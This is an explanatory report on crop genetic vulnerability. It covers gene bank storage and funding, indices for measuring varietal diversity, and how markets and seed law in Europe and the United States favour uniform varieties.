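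The committee warned that much of the dry bean crop depended on a dangerously small range of breeding material. Adams, who helped write the report, then compared bean varieties on 36 traits, weighted the varieties by area and concluded that pinto beans were most at risk, particularly in Colorado and Wyoming. Rust cut pinto bean yields in those states by 25 to 50% in 1981 and 1982, costing $15 to 20 million in 1982 alone.

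Despite the forecast, most pinto growers kept planting the susceptible varieties until the epidemic, and such varieties still covered 40% of pinto land in parts of the High Plains several years later. The epidemic did change breeding. USDA assigned a pathologist to bean rust in 1983, tested 1,118 stored bean samples and identified 70 races of the fungus. Breeders then released two pinto lines that resisted 33 races, and growers began to plant more varieties.

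### What farmers planted afterwards

In corn, the six leading inbred lines fell from 71% of hybrid land in 1969 to 43% in 1980. Donald Duvick, a breeder at Pioneer who surveyed his colleagues in 1981, found that only 5% of corn breeders considered genetic vulnerability a serious problem, while 32% had some concern and 64% thought it was not serious. Breeders trusted that they could replace a failed hybrid quickly, because farmers changed varieties often and companies had many lines in reserve. The events of 1970 to 1972 supported this view.

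Other crops give less reason for confidence. One variety made up 69% of American sweet potatoes in 1969 and 75% when a USDA committee reported in the late 1980s. The tart cherry industry relied on a single variety, Montmorency. The number of wheat varieties grew, but surveys gave conflicting results on whether the leading varieties' share of the crop had fallen by 1980.

Reliance on a single source of male sterility, the practice that caused the 1970 epidemic, also continued in other crops. The National Research Council reported that sunflower hybrids worldwide depended on one source. China's main hybrid rices shared another, and their area grew from 5 million hectares in 1979 to 15 million in 1990. Neither has caused a disaster like that of 1970, but Texas cytoplasm had also looked safe while its area was growing.

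No federal law limited how much of a crop could be planted to one variety or share one cytoplasm. The government also stopped collecting much of the information it needed to judge the risk. GAO reported in 1981 that USDA had not updated the 1969 figures, and the National Research Council noted in 1993 that the department no longer tracked how much land was planted to many varieties. The council concluded that vulnerability had probably fallen in the major crops of rich countries, but it credited faster turnover of varieties, which mostly came from competition among seed companies.

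More recently, Science Societies, which publishes news from the American agronomy and crop science societies, reported that researchers had found that the four leading corn-producing countries draw 84 to 88% of their breeding material from one American type, Corn Belt Dent. There is little sign that the calls for diversity after 1970 broadened the crop's genetic base, though the finding does not mean that these countries' crops share a weakness like that of Texas cytoplasm.

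### Boards, laws and audits

Policy had a clearer effect on seed storage. The government had been collecting foreign seed since the nineteenth century, and a 1946 law led to regional stations that kept and distributed it. In the early 1970s USDA and the states organized these stations into the National Plant Germplasm System (germplasm is seed or other living material that carries a plant's genes). A national committee coordinated the system, and from 1975 a National Plant Genetic Resources Board advised the secretary of agriculture.

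In April 1981, GAO reported that the National Plant Germplasm System was a loose collection of regional and local efforts with no overall plan, and that its national coordinator and committee controlled neither budgets nor staff. GAO recommended a central authority. USDA agreed that it needed a plan but attributed the lack of one to insufficient funding rather than poor management. The National Academies' *The U.S. National Plant Germplasm System* (1991) still found the system hampered by its decentralized structure.

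The 1990 Farm Bill strengthened the system and directed USDA to supply the material free of charge. The department has also set up committees of specialists to advise on each crop. In GAO's audit, *U.S. Department of Agriculture* (1997), just over half of these committees said the system's collections were diverse enough to reduce their crop's vulnerability. Almost three quarters said so when they included other freely available collections.

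### How a gene bank keeps seed alive

Collectors gather seed from farms, markets and wild plants, and breeders donate their own lines. Gene bank staff record where each sample came from and what it is. A breeder who needs drought tolerance, for example, can then start with samples from dry places.

USDA's *CGC Chairs Meeting* (2026) describes the next steps at Fort Collins, Colorado, where the system has its long-term storage. Technicians dry the seed in a room at 5 °C and 24% relative humidity, check its species and test how much of it will sprout. They count the seeds, seal them in foil packets or tubes, and store them at −18 °C or in the much colder vapor of liquid nitrogen. Cold and dryness slow the chemical damage that eventually kills a seed. Every 10 to 20 years the staff test a few seeds again.

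Some crops, such as apples, don't breed true from seed. Growers propagate apples from cuttings, so a gene bank has to keep living trees or freeze buds and shoot tips in liquid nitrogen. To check that a frozen bud is still alive, technicians thaw it and graft it onto a living plant.

When too few seeds sprout or the packet runs low, the gene bank has to regrow the sample. This is slow and costly, and the sample can lose diversity in the process. A traditional variety may contain several types of plant. If 5% of the plants carry a useful gene and the staff grow 20 plants for new seed, there is a 36% chance that none of them will have it (0.95²⁰). With 100 plants, the chance falls to 0.6%. Curators also have to keep neighboring samples of crops such as corn from pollinating one another.

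A second copy at another site protects against fire, a failed freezer or a bad regrowing season. The Fort Collins laboratory backs up the working collections around the country. GAO's *Better Collection and Maintenance Procedures Needed To Help Protect Agriculture's Germplasm Resources* (1981) found that curators had sent the laboratory samples of only about 51% of the material they held. By 1997 it had backups of 61% of about 440,000 samples. In February 2026 it held about 436,000 of the system's more than 600,000 samples, or roughly 70%.

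Testing and regrowing have fallen further behind. In 1997 two of the four main sites had tested less than a quarter of their seed in ten years. At one site about half of 60,000 samples needed regrowing, and one collection would have taken up to 75 years to regrow at the pace of the time. In 2026 USDA still listed growing backlogs as a risk. Retesting every seed sample at Fort Collins once in 10 to 20 years would take about 22,000 to 43,000 tests a year. The laboratory reported testing 12,930 samples, including newly arrived ones. If that figure covers one year, as seems likely, it is well below the number needed.

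### Svalbard and the collection from Aleppo

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault holds backup copies for gene banks around the world. Norway opened it in 2008 inside a mountain on an Arctic island. Refrigeration keeps the rooms at −18 °C, and the surrounding permafrost would keep them below freezing for a long time if the power failed. Depositors pay nothing for storage and still own their seed. Nobody else may open the boxes, so breeders send their requests to the gene bank that made the deposit. USDA had deposited 156,950 samples of 2,183 species by 2026, but its most recent shipment was in September 2023.

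The Syrian war led to the first withdrawal. The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) kept about 150,000 samples at its headquarters near Aleppo, including wheat, barley, lentils, chickpeas and their wild relatives. Many of the samples came from the region where people first domesticated these crops. ICARDA had started sending duplicates to Svalbard in 2008 and continued after the fighting began. By the time it lost access to the site, the vault held copies of more than 80% of the collection, and other gene banks held copies of most of the rest.

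In 2015 ICARDA took about 38,000 samples back from Svalbard. Its staff sowed them in Lebanon and Morocco, harvested fresh seed, and from 2017 returned new duplicates to the vault. The center made two more withdrawals, in 2017 and 2019. It could soon supply breeders again, but rebuilding the working collection took years because each packet held only a few hundred seeds and the staff had to regrow every sample.

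The vault saved the collection only because ICARDA had made the copies before it needed them and still had records, trained staff and land elsewhere. The vault does not store apples, bananas or other crops that growers propagate from cuttings, and it cannot keep cocoa or mango, whose seeds die when dried. Meltwater entered the access tunnel in 2016 but did not reach the seed, and Norway later rebuilt the tunnel.

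### From a stored packet to a farmer's field

Even a stored variety that is ready to grow takes time to multiply. Suppose a gene bank has 500 wheat seeds, each seed sown yields 40, and farmers sow 2.5 million seeds per hectare. Producing enough seed for a million hectares would take about six generations, or six years with one crop a year and three years with two.

Most samples in gene banks are old varieties or wild plants that yield poorly or ripen at the wrong time on modern farms. A breeder has to find a useful gene among thousands of samples, often with little help from the records. In 1997, three quarters of the crop committees said the system had too little information on traits such as disease resistance and yield. The breeder then has to move the gene into a good variety by the repeated backcrossing that multilines also require. Many breeders prefer to cross their best lines with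 one another as long as yields keep rising. In the 1980s, less than 1% of American hybrid corn had ancestry from outside North American varieties and lines.

A stored gene can still be very valuable. In the early 1970s grassy stunt, a virus disease spread by insects, was damaging rice across Asia. Scientists at the International Rice Research Institute tested more than 6,000 samples and found strong resistance in one sample of a wild rice, *Oryza nivara*. By 1974 they had bred it into varieties for farmers. Breeders and farmers then relied on this one gene across a large area, and the National Research Council reports that a second strain of the virus overcame it after about a decade of planting.

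### The system's budget and staff in 2025 and 2026

The germplasm system had a budget of $23.3 million in 1996. Before the cuts of 2025 it had $38 million a year and 300 scientists at 22 stations, according to Agri-Pulse's *DOGE cuts to seed bank system put food security at risk*, an opinion article critical of the cuts. Consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1996 and the collection has grown by more than a third, so real funding fell overall and by about 40% per sample, although the two budget figures may not cover exactly the same costs.

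In early 2025 the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) fired some of the system's staff. A court ordered some scientists reinstated, but Farah Siddiqi of Ohio News Connection reported that many had not returned and that the year's regrowing of seed was at risk. Old seed keeps losing viability until someone plants it, though the harm from a missed season may not be visible.

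The administration's 2026 budget request would cut the main appropriation of the Agricultural Research Service, which runs most of the system, from $1.79 billion to $1.70 billion. The agency's staff would fall by 21%, from 5,816 to 4,588, partly because many employees had already left in 2025 (USDA's budget notes). These figures cover all of the agency's research, of which the gene banks are a small part.

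The request also proposed closing the Illinois laboratories that house the national soybean collection and a collection of corn genetic stocks (Smith 2025, *Seed Labs on Closure List*). USDA planned to move their work to other laboratories. Nine Democratic lawmakers objected that moving or merging the laboratories would disrupt research that farmers depend on (DTN 2025). In March 2026 USDA still counted 22 gene bank units, the same number of sites as in 1997.

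USDA is also closing its large research center at Beltsville, Maryland, and has set aside $12 million of that center's money to design a central distribution site for the germplasm system in Ames, Iowa. GAO and the Academy had asked for central management, not for seed to be kept in one place. A single site could fill orders more cheaply, but if working collections move there too, the copies at Fort Collins and Svalbard will matter more. Nearly a third of the system's samples have no copy at Fort Collins.

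## Measuring the diversity of crops as planted

Farmers may sow most of their wheat land with a handful of varieties even when gene banks hold thousands. To judge how vulnerable a crop is, researchers need to know how much land each variety covers and how much the varieties differ. Governments often publish only the number of varieties. When France set up indicators for its national biodiversity strategy, the only ones for farm genetics were the numbers of animal breeds and plant varieties. *Quels indicateurs pour suivre la diversité génétique des plantes cultivées* (Goffaux, Goldringer and colleagues, 2011) explains that the variety count is misleading because it gives a variety grown on ten hectares the same weight as one grown on a million, leaves out unregistered traditional varieties, and ignores how closely the varieties are related.

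### From a count to an effective number

The simplest measure that uses area is the share planted to the leading varieties, as in the National Academy of Sciences' figures for 1969. If four wheat varieties cover 40, 30, 20 and 10% of a region, the top two have a 70% share. The measure is easy to understand, but it depends on how many varieties the analyst includes.

Simpson's index uses all the shares. It is the probability that two plants picked at random from the region belong to different varieties:

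Simpson's index = 1 − Σp²

where p is each variety's share. The squares add up to 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, so the index is 0.70. Dividing 1 by the sum of squares gives the effective number of varieties, which is the number of equally common varieties that would produce the same index. Here it is 3.3. The sum of squares also has a meaning for disease. If spores scattered evenly over the region, 30% of them would land on the variety they came from.

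Shannon's index, −Σ p ln p, gives more weight to rare varieties. For this region it is 1.28, and raising e to that power gives an effective number of 3.6 varieties.

Suppose the first three varieties share one resistance gene. The region then has two resistance types, on 90% and 10% of the land, and the effective number drops to 1.2. A race that overcomes the shared gene can attack 90% of the crop. The table also shows the effect of replacing the smallest of the four varieties with ten minor ones, each on 1% of the land.

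| | Four varieties | Smallest replaced by ten minor ones | Four varieties grouped by resistance gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of types | 4 | 13 | 2 |
| Simpson's index | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Effective number (Simpson) | 3.3 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Effective number (Shannon) | 3.6 | 4.5 | 1.4 |

The ten extra names more than triple the count but hardly change Simpson's index, because the same three varieties still cover 90% of the land. Grouping the varieties by resistance gene changes the result far more, so the choice of categories matters more than the choice of formula.

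The four barley mixtures grown in East Germany contained eight varieties. If farmers had planted each mixture on an equal area, the effective number of varieties would have been 6.4, but the effective number of main mildew resistances only about four. Most of the mixtures had nearly that many on their own, so the four together were hardly more diverse in resistance than a single field.

Ecologists separate these levels by dividing the effective number for a whole region by the average for the places within it, which gives the effective number of distinct places. This number was barely above one for the East German mixtures.

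### Pedigrees and DNA markers

Varieties with different names may be close relatives. When breeders have published the parents, researchers can estimate how many genes two varieties share. The usual estimate, the coefficient of parentage, assumes that a variety gets half its genes from each parent and that the landraces at the top of the family tree are unrelated. Two pure lines from the same cross of unrelated parents then have a coefficient of 0.5.

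To weight relatedness by area, one multiplies together the two shares and the coefficient for each pair of varieties, then adds the results to the sum of squares. If the two largest varieties in the example came from one such cross, the sum would rise from 0.30 to 0.42, and the effective number of unrelated varieties would fall from 3.3 to 2.4.

Researchers can measure the similarity between varieties directly with DNA markers. At each marker, they record which version of a short piece of DNA each variety carries, then calculate the chance that two varieties picked at random carry different versions. The average over all markers is called Nei's index. It treats all varieties as equally common, but researchers can weight each variety by the area planted with it. Goffaux and colleagues call the weighted version H*.

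Pedigrees and markers describe the genome in general and can miss a shared resistance gene. Goffaux and colleagues suggest that their method could instead use either stretches of DNA that carry useful genes or traits such as disease resistance. That would come closer to measuring functional diversity.

### French wheat from 1912 to 2006

France has one of the longest records of what farmers planted. Goffaux and colleagues collected more than 55,000 figures on the area planted with individual wheat varieties in French *départements* (administrative districts). They combined these with genetic data from 1,104 varieties, each tested at 35 DNA markers.

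The number of recorded wheat varieties rose six- or sevenfold between 1912 and 2006. In the Pas-de-Calais it went from 9 to 74. But Simpson's index for France as a whole stayed about the same, because a few leading varieties dominated throughout and most of the additional ones grew on small areas. Soissons, one of the leading varieties, covered about a third of the national wheat area in the early 1990s.

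In the late 1960s and the 1970s, a typical district grew about as many varieties as in 1912 but shared more of them with other districts. H*, the marker index weighted by area, was highest nationally in the early 1950s. It fell in the 1960s, recovered until the mid-1980s as breeders brought in new genes for short straw and disease resistance, and then fell again as the leading varieties became more closely related.

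Over the same century the varieties themselves became more uniform. Landraces contained many slightly different plant types, and the early bred lines, from 1884 to 1945, still varied somewhat.

| Year | Landraces | Early bred lines | Modern pure lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 | 57% | 43% | 0% |
| 1950 | 8% | 90% | 2% |
| 1964 | 0% | 5% | 95% |
| 1972 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

To include this loss, the French group built HT*, an index that combines the number of varieties, their areas, and the genetic differences between and within them. Bonneuil and colleagues published it in *A new integrative indicator to assess crop genetic diversity* (2012). Gene banks usually supplied only one genetic profile for each landrace, so the group had to estimate the diversity within landraces from other studies. It assumed that 40% of landrace diversity lay between varieties and 60% within them, and therefore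 divided the measured diversity by 0.4. HT* fell steeply between 1912 and 1964, and the group concluded that French wheat had become much more homogeneous.

The critique *A new integrative indicator to assess crop genetic diversity?* found that this calculation greatly overstates diversity in the landrace period. Suppose every landrace has two versions of a gene in equal proportions. Two plants picked at random, whether from the same landrace or different ones, then differ half the time, so total diversity is 0.5. If a gene bank keeps one line from each landrace, about half the lines have each version, and the diversity between lines is also 0.5. The single lines already contain nearly all the diversity, so adding an estimate for the diversity within landraces counts it twice. The index can reach 2.5 in theory, which suggests a problem because it is based on the probability that two grains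 differ, and a probability cannot exceed 1.

The critique is convincing, and it removes most of the evidence for a steep national decline before 1950. *Explaining the decrease in the genetic diversity of wheat in France* also relies on HT*, so it has the same problem. The H* evidence that the leading varieties became more closely related after the early 1950s does not depend on the disputed step. Even if total diversity changed little, the shift from landraces to pure lines matters for disease, because diversity within a field slows an epidemic more than the same diversity spread between fields.

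### American wheat, corn and soybeans

American wheat has clearly become more diverse. Chai, Pardey and Silverstein (2022), in *Scientific Selection*, compiled the planted areas and pedigrees of 1,353 varieties grown between 1919 and 2019.

| | 1919 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Major varieties grown | 33 | 186 |
| Varieties per million acres | 0.8 | 9.1 |
| Share of area in the top 20 varieties | 99% | 68% |
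| Share of area in varieties under 5 years old | 1.3% | 36% |
| Average age of varieties, weighted by area | 36.4 years | 9.3 years |

The top five wheat varieties covered 88% of the area in 1919 and 34% in 1964. Chai and colleagues found that diversity also rose in most large wheat states when they allowed for how closely the varieties were related. Over the century, winter wheat in Washington averaged 6.7 effectively distinct varieties a year, compared with 3.2 in Wyoming. Farmers also came to replace varieties faster, which can work like rotating resistance genes if the new varieties carry different ones.

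The method treats every variety as uniform, so it leaves out the diversity within the landraces that American farmers still grew in 1919. Plantings were also unusually concentrated at the start. Wheat was an introduced crop, and a few varieties such as Turkey covered much of the land, so diversity could increase more easily than in France.

The recent data are weaker. The U.S. Department of Agriculture (USDA) published the area of each variety every five years until 1984, covering 42 states. For later years Chai and colleagues had to rely on state agencies, and from 2000 they had figures for only 16 states, which grew 89% of the crop in 2019. They filled gaps by interpolation. Their indices fall after 2016, which they attribute to missing reports.

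American corn and soybeans have no public record comparable to the wheat series through 2019. Seed companies usually keep the parents of their current hybrids confidential, and market research firms sell their surveys of farmers' seed purchases. Much of the public information about corn in 1980 comes from a questionnaire by Duvick, a breeder at Pioneer, published as *Genetic Diversity in Major Farm Crops on the Farm and in Reserve*. He received 101 replies from breeders of several crops, 23 of them corn breeders.

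USDA publishes the area of genetically engineered crops. In 2024, herbicide-tolerant varieties made up 96% of the American soybean area, and varieties with a Bt trait made up 86% of the corn area. But companies add these traits to many varieties, so the figures don't show how closely related the planted varieties are.

Seed sales are an imperfect substitute for planting surveys. Since the 1970s, French farmers have bought certified seed for only about half their wheat and sown the rest with seed saved from their own harvests. Even a complete planting survey would not be enough to calculate an effective number of resistance types, because breeders don't always know or publish which resistance genes a variety carries.

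### Did modern breeding narrow diversity?

In *Genetic diversity trends in twentieth century crop cultivars* (2010), Mark van de Wouw, Theo van Hintum and colleagues combined 44 papers on eight field crops. They found no gradual narrowing of diversity among newly released varieties, but a drop of about 6% from the 1950s to the 1960s, followed by an apparent recovery. They left out landraces, and most of the papers covered released varieties regardless of how much area farmers planted with each.

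By contrast, Fu and Somers (2009), in *Genome-wide reduction of genetic diversity in wheat breeding*, tested 75 Canadian spring wheats and found losses of diversity across the genome, though they acknowledged that most earlier DNA studies had found little reduction. In American wheat, T. S. Cox and colleagues reported in 1986 that diversity had risen since 1919 in hard red winter wheat but fallen in soft red winter wheat.

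Some of the disagreement arises because researchers count different things. Suppose three versions of a gene make up 50, 49 and 1% of a crop. If the rarest disappears, the number of versions falls by a third, but Nei's index falls by only 2%. A breeder looking for new resistance may need that rare version, but its loss hardly changes how an epidemic would spread this year.

The starting date of a study matters even more. Goffaux and colleagues found 20 studies that followed wheat diversity over long periods. Half reported a decline, and half reported stability or an increase. Only four included landraces in their DNA comparisons, and all four found a decline. Most likely, wheat lost diversity when bred varieties replaced landraces and has shown no consistent trend since. However, the evidence for that early loss comes from only four studies, and surviving landrace samples may not represent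 what farmers once grew.

Reviews that cover landraces on farms, wild relatives and gene banks as well as modern varieties find more loss. For *Crop genetic erosion*, Colin Khoury and 14 colleagues examined hundreds of studies. According to New Phytologist's *Crop diversity needed today for tomorrow's food security and nutrition*, 95% of the studies found a change in diversity and almost 80% found some loss. These percentages count studies and don't measure how much diversity crops lost. Researchers may also be more likely to study places where they suspect a decline.

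Khoury and colleagues reported in 2014 that national food supplies became 36% more similar between 1961 and 2009. The average country came to eat a wider range of crops in more even proportions, but countries increasingly ate the same ones, much as French districts came to grow the same wheats. Chai and colleagues calculate that wheat, rice, sugar, corn and soybeans supplied just over half of the world's food calories in 2018. These figures describe the mix of crop species, so they don't show whether breeders narrowed the diversity within each crop.

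### Weaknesses that no index can show

A diversity index includes only the differences that someone has chosen to record. Before the 1970 corn blight, indices based on pedigrees or nuclear DNA markers would not have included Texas cytoplasm. If 85% of the crop had it, the effective number of cytoplasm types was at most 1.4, which seed companies could have calculated from their own records.

Researchers could calculate an effective number for each feature known to be shared by much of a crop, such as its source of male sterility or its genes for short straw. This would show how much of the crop could fail together if one of these features turned out to be a weakness, but not how likely that is. In 1969 these features would have included Texas cytoplasm, along with many that have never caused trouble.

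## Why farmers, processors and seed law favor uniform varieties

Farmers can have good reason to plant more wheat with a particular resistance gene even when they know how much of the region's wheat already shares it. The best variety usually earns the most money, and buyers ask for it by name. In Europe, a new variety generally cannot be sold unless its plants are nearly alike.

### The farmer's choice of variety

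British farmers can look up the best wheat each year in the Recommended Lists of AHDB, a board they fund through a levy. The lists give each variety's yield and disease scores in pure stands, so they don't show how a particular blend would do. The top variety may yield only 2 or 3% more than the next few, but seed and fertilizer cost about the same for all of them, so the extra grain is nearly all profit.

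A pure stand is also easier to manage. All the plants reach each growth stage together, so one date suits the whole field for each application of nitrogen, weedkiller or straw-shortening chemicals. A farmer growing a mixture has to wait for the latest variety to ripen before harvesting, and in a wet summer the earliest may sprout in the ear meanwhile. Blending the seed also takes some care because grain weight differs between varieties. If a thousand grains of one variety weigh 40 g and a thousand of another weigh 50 g, equal numbers of plants require 44 kg of the first for every 56 kg of the second.

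Fungicide removes much of the remaining reason to mix. In Wolfe's barley trials, spraying pure stands raised yields as much as mixing did. Mixing is cheaper, but a spray can also control diseases that the mixture wasn't designed for, and it lets the farmer keep growing the variety the buyer wants.

### Who bears the epidemic risk

Suppose a district has 100 farms of equal size. The best variety yields 8.0 tonnes per hectare in a year without an epidemic, and the other varieties yield 7.7. A certain fungus can infect the best variety but not the others. If all 100 farms grow the best variety, an epidemic occurs in one year out of ten and reduces their yield by 2.5 tonnes per hectare. If fewer farms grow it, the chance of an epidemic falls in proportion.

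| Farms growing the best variety | Chance of an epidemic each year | Average yield of the best variety | Average yield of the others | District average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 7.75 | – | 7.75 |
| 80 | 8% | 7.80 | 7.70 | 7.78 |
| 60 | 6% | 7.85 | 7.70 | 7.79 |
| 40 | 4% | 7.90 | 7.70 | 7.78 |
| 0 | 0% | – | 7.70 | 7.70 |

Whatever the neighbors do, the best variety yields more on average, so every farm plants it. But the district would harvest the most if 40 of the 100 farms grew something else. The first farm to switch loses 0.05 tonnes per hectare, while the other 99 together gain about 0.25. If 40 farms switched, the remaining 60 would gain enough to compensate them and have some left over, but in practice nobody collects the money to pay them. The refuge rules for Bt crops addressed a similar problem by making every grower give up a little.

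Farmers do respond to a risk they can see. If an epidemic in this example cost 4 tonnes per hectare, growing the best variety everywhere would bring in only 7.6 tonnes, and farms would abandon it until about 75 were left growing it, twice as many as would be best for the district. But farms would switch only if they knew the risk, and corn growers in the spring of 1970 did not.

Suppose farmers can also spray fungicide when an epidemic starts, at a cost worth 0.3 tonnes, and limit the damage to 0.5 tonnes. The district then does best if every farm grows the top variety, as long as the fungicide works. But each spraying favors fungus strains that resist the fungicide, and the wind carries them to neighboring farms, so the farmers share that risk too.

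The problem is less serious for variety mixtures than for regional gene deployment, because the spores are lost within the farmer's own field and the farmer keeps much of the benefit. This may be why wheat mixtures spread in Oregon and Washington without a government program, while the oat zones never became a binding arrangement.

### Buyers who want a named variety

British millers sort wheat varieties into four groups, with the most reliable bread wheats in Group 1. A typical bread wheat contract calls for Group 1 grain with 13% protein. Maltsters are stricter than millers. In Britain and the United States, industry committees approve barley varieties for malting after several years of tests, from small batches to full-scale brewing or distilling. The committees test each variety separately, so a blend of approved varieties is not itself approved.

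Varieties sprout at different speeds, so maltsters set the timing and temperature for each variety, and changing these settings for every delivery would be expensive. Millers routinely blend wheats, but they want to choose the proportions themselves. The proportions in a field mixture shift with the weather and with competition between plants.

Farmers usually choose between a single variety and a mixture based on the price difference. If a buyer pays 10% more for a named variety, a mixture that the buyer won't accept would have to yield 10% more to earn as much, which is far above the usual gain from mixing.

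Shoppers also buy potatoes, apples and rice by variety name, and makers of frozen fries buy from short lists of approved varieties. The Russet Burbank potato is more than a century old and susceptible to late blight, but it is still one of the main varieties for American fries. Approval takes years, so it also slows the replacement of varieties. After 1970, American corn breeders were reassured by how quickly varieties were replaced.

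Buyers can adapt, however. Planting surveys by FranceAgriMer, the French farm-market agency, show that mixtures rose from a few percent of the soft wheat area in the mid-2010s to more than a tenth in the early 2020s. Farmers can reassure a miller by blending only varieties the mill already accepts.

### What mixing does to grain quality

Most trials don't support processors' common assumption that mixing varieties lowers grain quality, provided the varieties suit the same use. The evidence includes the East German malting mixtures, the Elm Farm trials in England and trials in Scotland. The Scottish trials, with malting barley and with wheat for grain whisky, generally found mixtures close to the average of their varieties or slightly better. Less disease probably helps, since healthy leaves fill the grain better.

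The average of the component varieties is a reasonable guide to a mixture's protein content, because protein blends by weight. Equal amounts of grain with 13.4% and 12.8% protein give 13.1%, so mixing can bring the lower-protein grain over a 13% threshold. Other mixtures can bring the higher-protein grain below it.

For some other measures the average is misleading. Millers check for sprouted grain with the falling number, the seconds a plunger takes to sink through a hot paste of flour and water. Sprouting produces an enzyme that breaks down starch and thins the paste, and British bread contracts usually ask for at least 250 seconds. To predict a blend, millers first convert each falling number (FN) to a liquefaction number:

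liquefaction number = 6,000 / (FN − 50)

Unlike the falling number, the liquefaction number averages by weight. Sound grain with a falling number of 350 seconds has a liquefaction number of 20, and badly sprouted grain at 100 seconds has 120. Mixing equal parts gives 70, which converts back to a falling number of about 136 seconds, far below the simple average of 225. One variety that sprouts early can therefore spoil the whole load. Growers can reduce this risk by choosing varieties that resist sprouting and ripen at about the same time.

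Trial averages can also hide uneven malting. A laboratory may measure an acceptable extract from a batch in which some grains have malted too far and others have barely started. The East German mixtures contained matched varieties, so their success doesn't show that any blend of malting barleys would be acceptable. On the whole the evidence favors accepting planned mixtures, but a processor has good reason to refuse an unknown one.

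### European registration tests

In the European Union, a company can normally sell cereal seed only after a member state has listed the variety in its official catalogue. The variety must first pass a test of distinctness, uniformity and stability (DUS). Examiners grow it beside existing varieties and record features such as height, ear shape and the waxy bloom on the leaves. It must differ clearly from every known variety in at least one feature, its plants must be alike, and it must stay the same when multiplied.

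Examiners testing a self-pollinating cereal for uniformity usually accept no more than about five off-type plants in 2,000. An equal mixture of two distinguishable varieties would have about 1,000. A landrace or a population bred from many crosses also fails, because the breeder wanted its plants to differ. Certified seed of wheat and barley must also be at least 99% true to variety, or 99.7% in the first certified generation.

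Distinctness, uniformity and stability (DUS) testing does little to promote functional diversity. A wheat variety that differs from its relatives only in ear shape counts as distinct even if it carries the same resistance genes as every popular variety.

New varieties of field crops must also pass a test of value for cultivation and use (VCU). Officials compare each candidate with current varieties, usually for at least two years, on yield, disease resistance, behavior in different environments and quality. The candidate must be a clear improvement for some region or use. The test keeps poor seed off the market, and officials do credit resistance. But they judge each variety by its own performance, so a slightly lower-yielding wheat with a rare resistance gene gets no credit for making the region's crop less vulnerable to disease.

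The 1966 directive on cereal seed allows companies to sell a mixture of varieties of one species if the mixture is likely to be particularly effective against a disease or pest and each variety meets the ordinary rules before mixing. Denmark's rules for barley mixtures were an early national scheme of this kind. Farmers can also blend seed for their own fields. The rules restrict populations more, because populations do not consist of separate registered varieties.

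### Breeders' rights

Plant breeders' rights also favor uniform varieties. Most countries that grant these rights follow the UPOV convention, an international treaty first signed in 1961. The holder of an EU right controls commercial seed production of the variety for 25 years, or 30 for potatoes, vines and trees, and collects a royalty on seed. Other breeders may still use the variety in their own crosses.

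A variety must be new and pass the test for distinctness, uniformity and stability (DUS) to qualify for plant breeders' rights. A breeder who spends ten years on a deliberately diverse population therefore can't collect royalties on it, and a competitor can multiply and sell it. This gives private companies a strong reason to breed pure lines, whatever farmers might prefer.

Each variety in a mixture can have its own legal protection, but a seed company needs a license from every breeder involved, and these breeders are often competitors. Mixing its own varieties is simpler for the company, but they may share parents and resistance genes, which would reduce the benefit of mixing.

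### Looser rules in the United States

The United States does not generally require varieties to pass a government test before sale. The Federal Seed Act of 1939 mainly requires truthful labels, and the label on a blend must name each component that makes up more than 5% of it. Certification is voluntary for most crops. Oregon seed companies could therefore sell wheat mixtures and change them without having to show an authority that the mixtures controlled disease.

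To be protected under the US Plant Variety Protection Act of 1970, a variety must also be uniform. Companies can patent varieties as well, and patent licenses often forbid farmers to save seed, which prevents them from resowing a mixture from their harvest.

Seed law probably does not explain most of the uniformity. Companies in the United States could sell almost any hybrid they liked, yet Texas cytoplasm spread through most of the corn crop. In Denmark, barley mixtures were legal but stayed a minority crop. European law shuts out some kinds of diverse crop almost completely, but prices and buyers still limit how much farmers grow of the kinds it allows.

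### Swiss payments for unsprayed grain

Since 1992, Switzerland's Extenso program has paid farmers a fixed amount per hectare to grow cereals without fungicides, insecticides or growth regulators. In recent years the payment for wheat has been 400 francs a hectare. At a Swiss price of around 500 francs a tonne, this is worth 0.8 tonnes of grain, more than the half tonne that spraying gained in Wolfe's barley trials.

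Roughly half of Swiss wheat has been in the program in recent years, so the payment persuaded many farmers to stop spraying. The payment also made disease resistance worth more to them, and Swiss breeders and official testers grow wheat without fungicide to find varieties that suit these farms.

The program had a much weaker effect on diversity. Farmers could qualify by sowing one resistant variety over the whole farm, and a single wheat variety still dominated the Swiss wheat area in the 1990s. Mixtures became more attractive, but the program paid no extra for them. A government that wants different resistance genes in neighboring fields would have to pay specifically for that, and it would need to know which genes each variety carries.

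### Populations in organic farming

Wolfe also helped to start the British work on wheat populations. From 2001 he and his colleagues crossed about 20 wheats in many combinations, pooled the offspring and let them adapt in the field. The plants in such a crop can all differ, so it could not pass the DUS test. In 2014 the European Commission opened a temporary experiment that let companies sell populations of wheat, barley, oats and maize, and the British wheat was among those sold.

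Regulation 2018/848, the EU's organic farming law, has permanently allowed the sale of "organic heterogeneous material" since January 2022. This is a group of plants of one species that share some visible traits but differ widely in genes and appearance. The supplier sends the authorities a description of the material, its parents and how it was bred. If the authorities raise no questions within three months, the supplier may sell the seed without DUS tests, VCU tests or certification, though it must still meet health and quality standards.

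The definition excludes mixtures of varieties, which remain under the ordinary seed rules. Organic farms cover only about a tenth of EU farmland. Populations suit bakers and millers who buy from farmers they know, but they have no variety name for a large mill to put in a contract. The new rule made such crops legal without bringing them into large-scale grain growing.

### The reform of European seed law

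On June 15, 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on one regulation to replace ten seed directives, some from the 1960s. A first attempt at reform had failed in 2014. According to the Council of the EU's *Regulation on the production and marketing of plant reproductive material* (2026), the value test stays mandatory for agricultural plants other than turf grasses, and for potatoes and vines, under the new name "value for sustainable cultivation and use".

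The largest change for diversity is to the rules on conservation varieties, which are mostly old or regional types with lighter registration rules. Under a 2008 directive, growers may normally market a conservation variety of a field crop only in its region of origin, and each wheat or barley variety may supply no more than 0.3% of the country's seed for that crop, or enough for 100 hectares if that is more. *EU seed law* (2026), a press release from the Austrian seed-saving association ARCHE NOAH, announces the end of both limits. The association says it also defeated an attempt to restrict the change to fruit and vegetables, which would have left out cereals.

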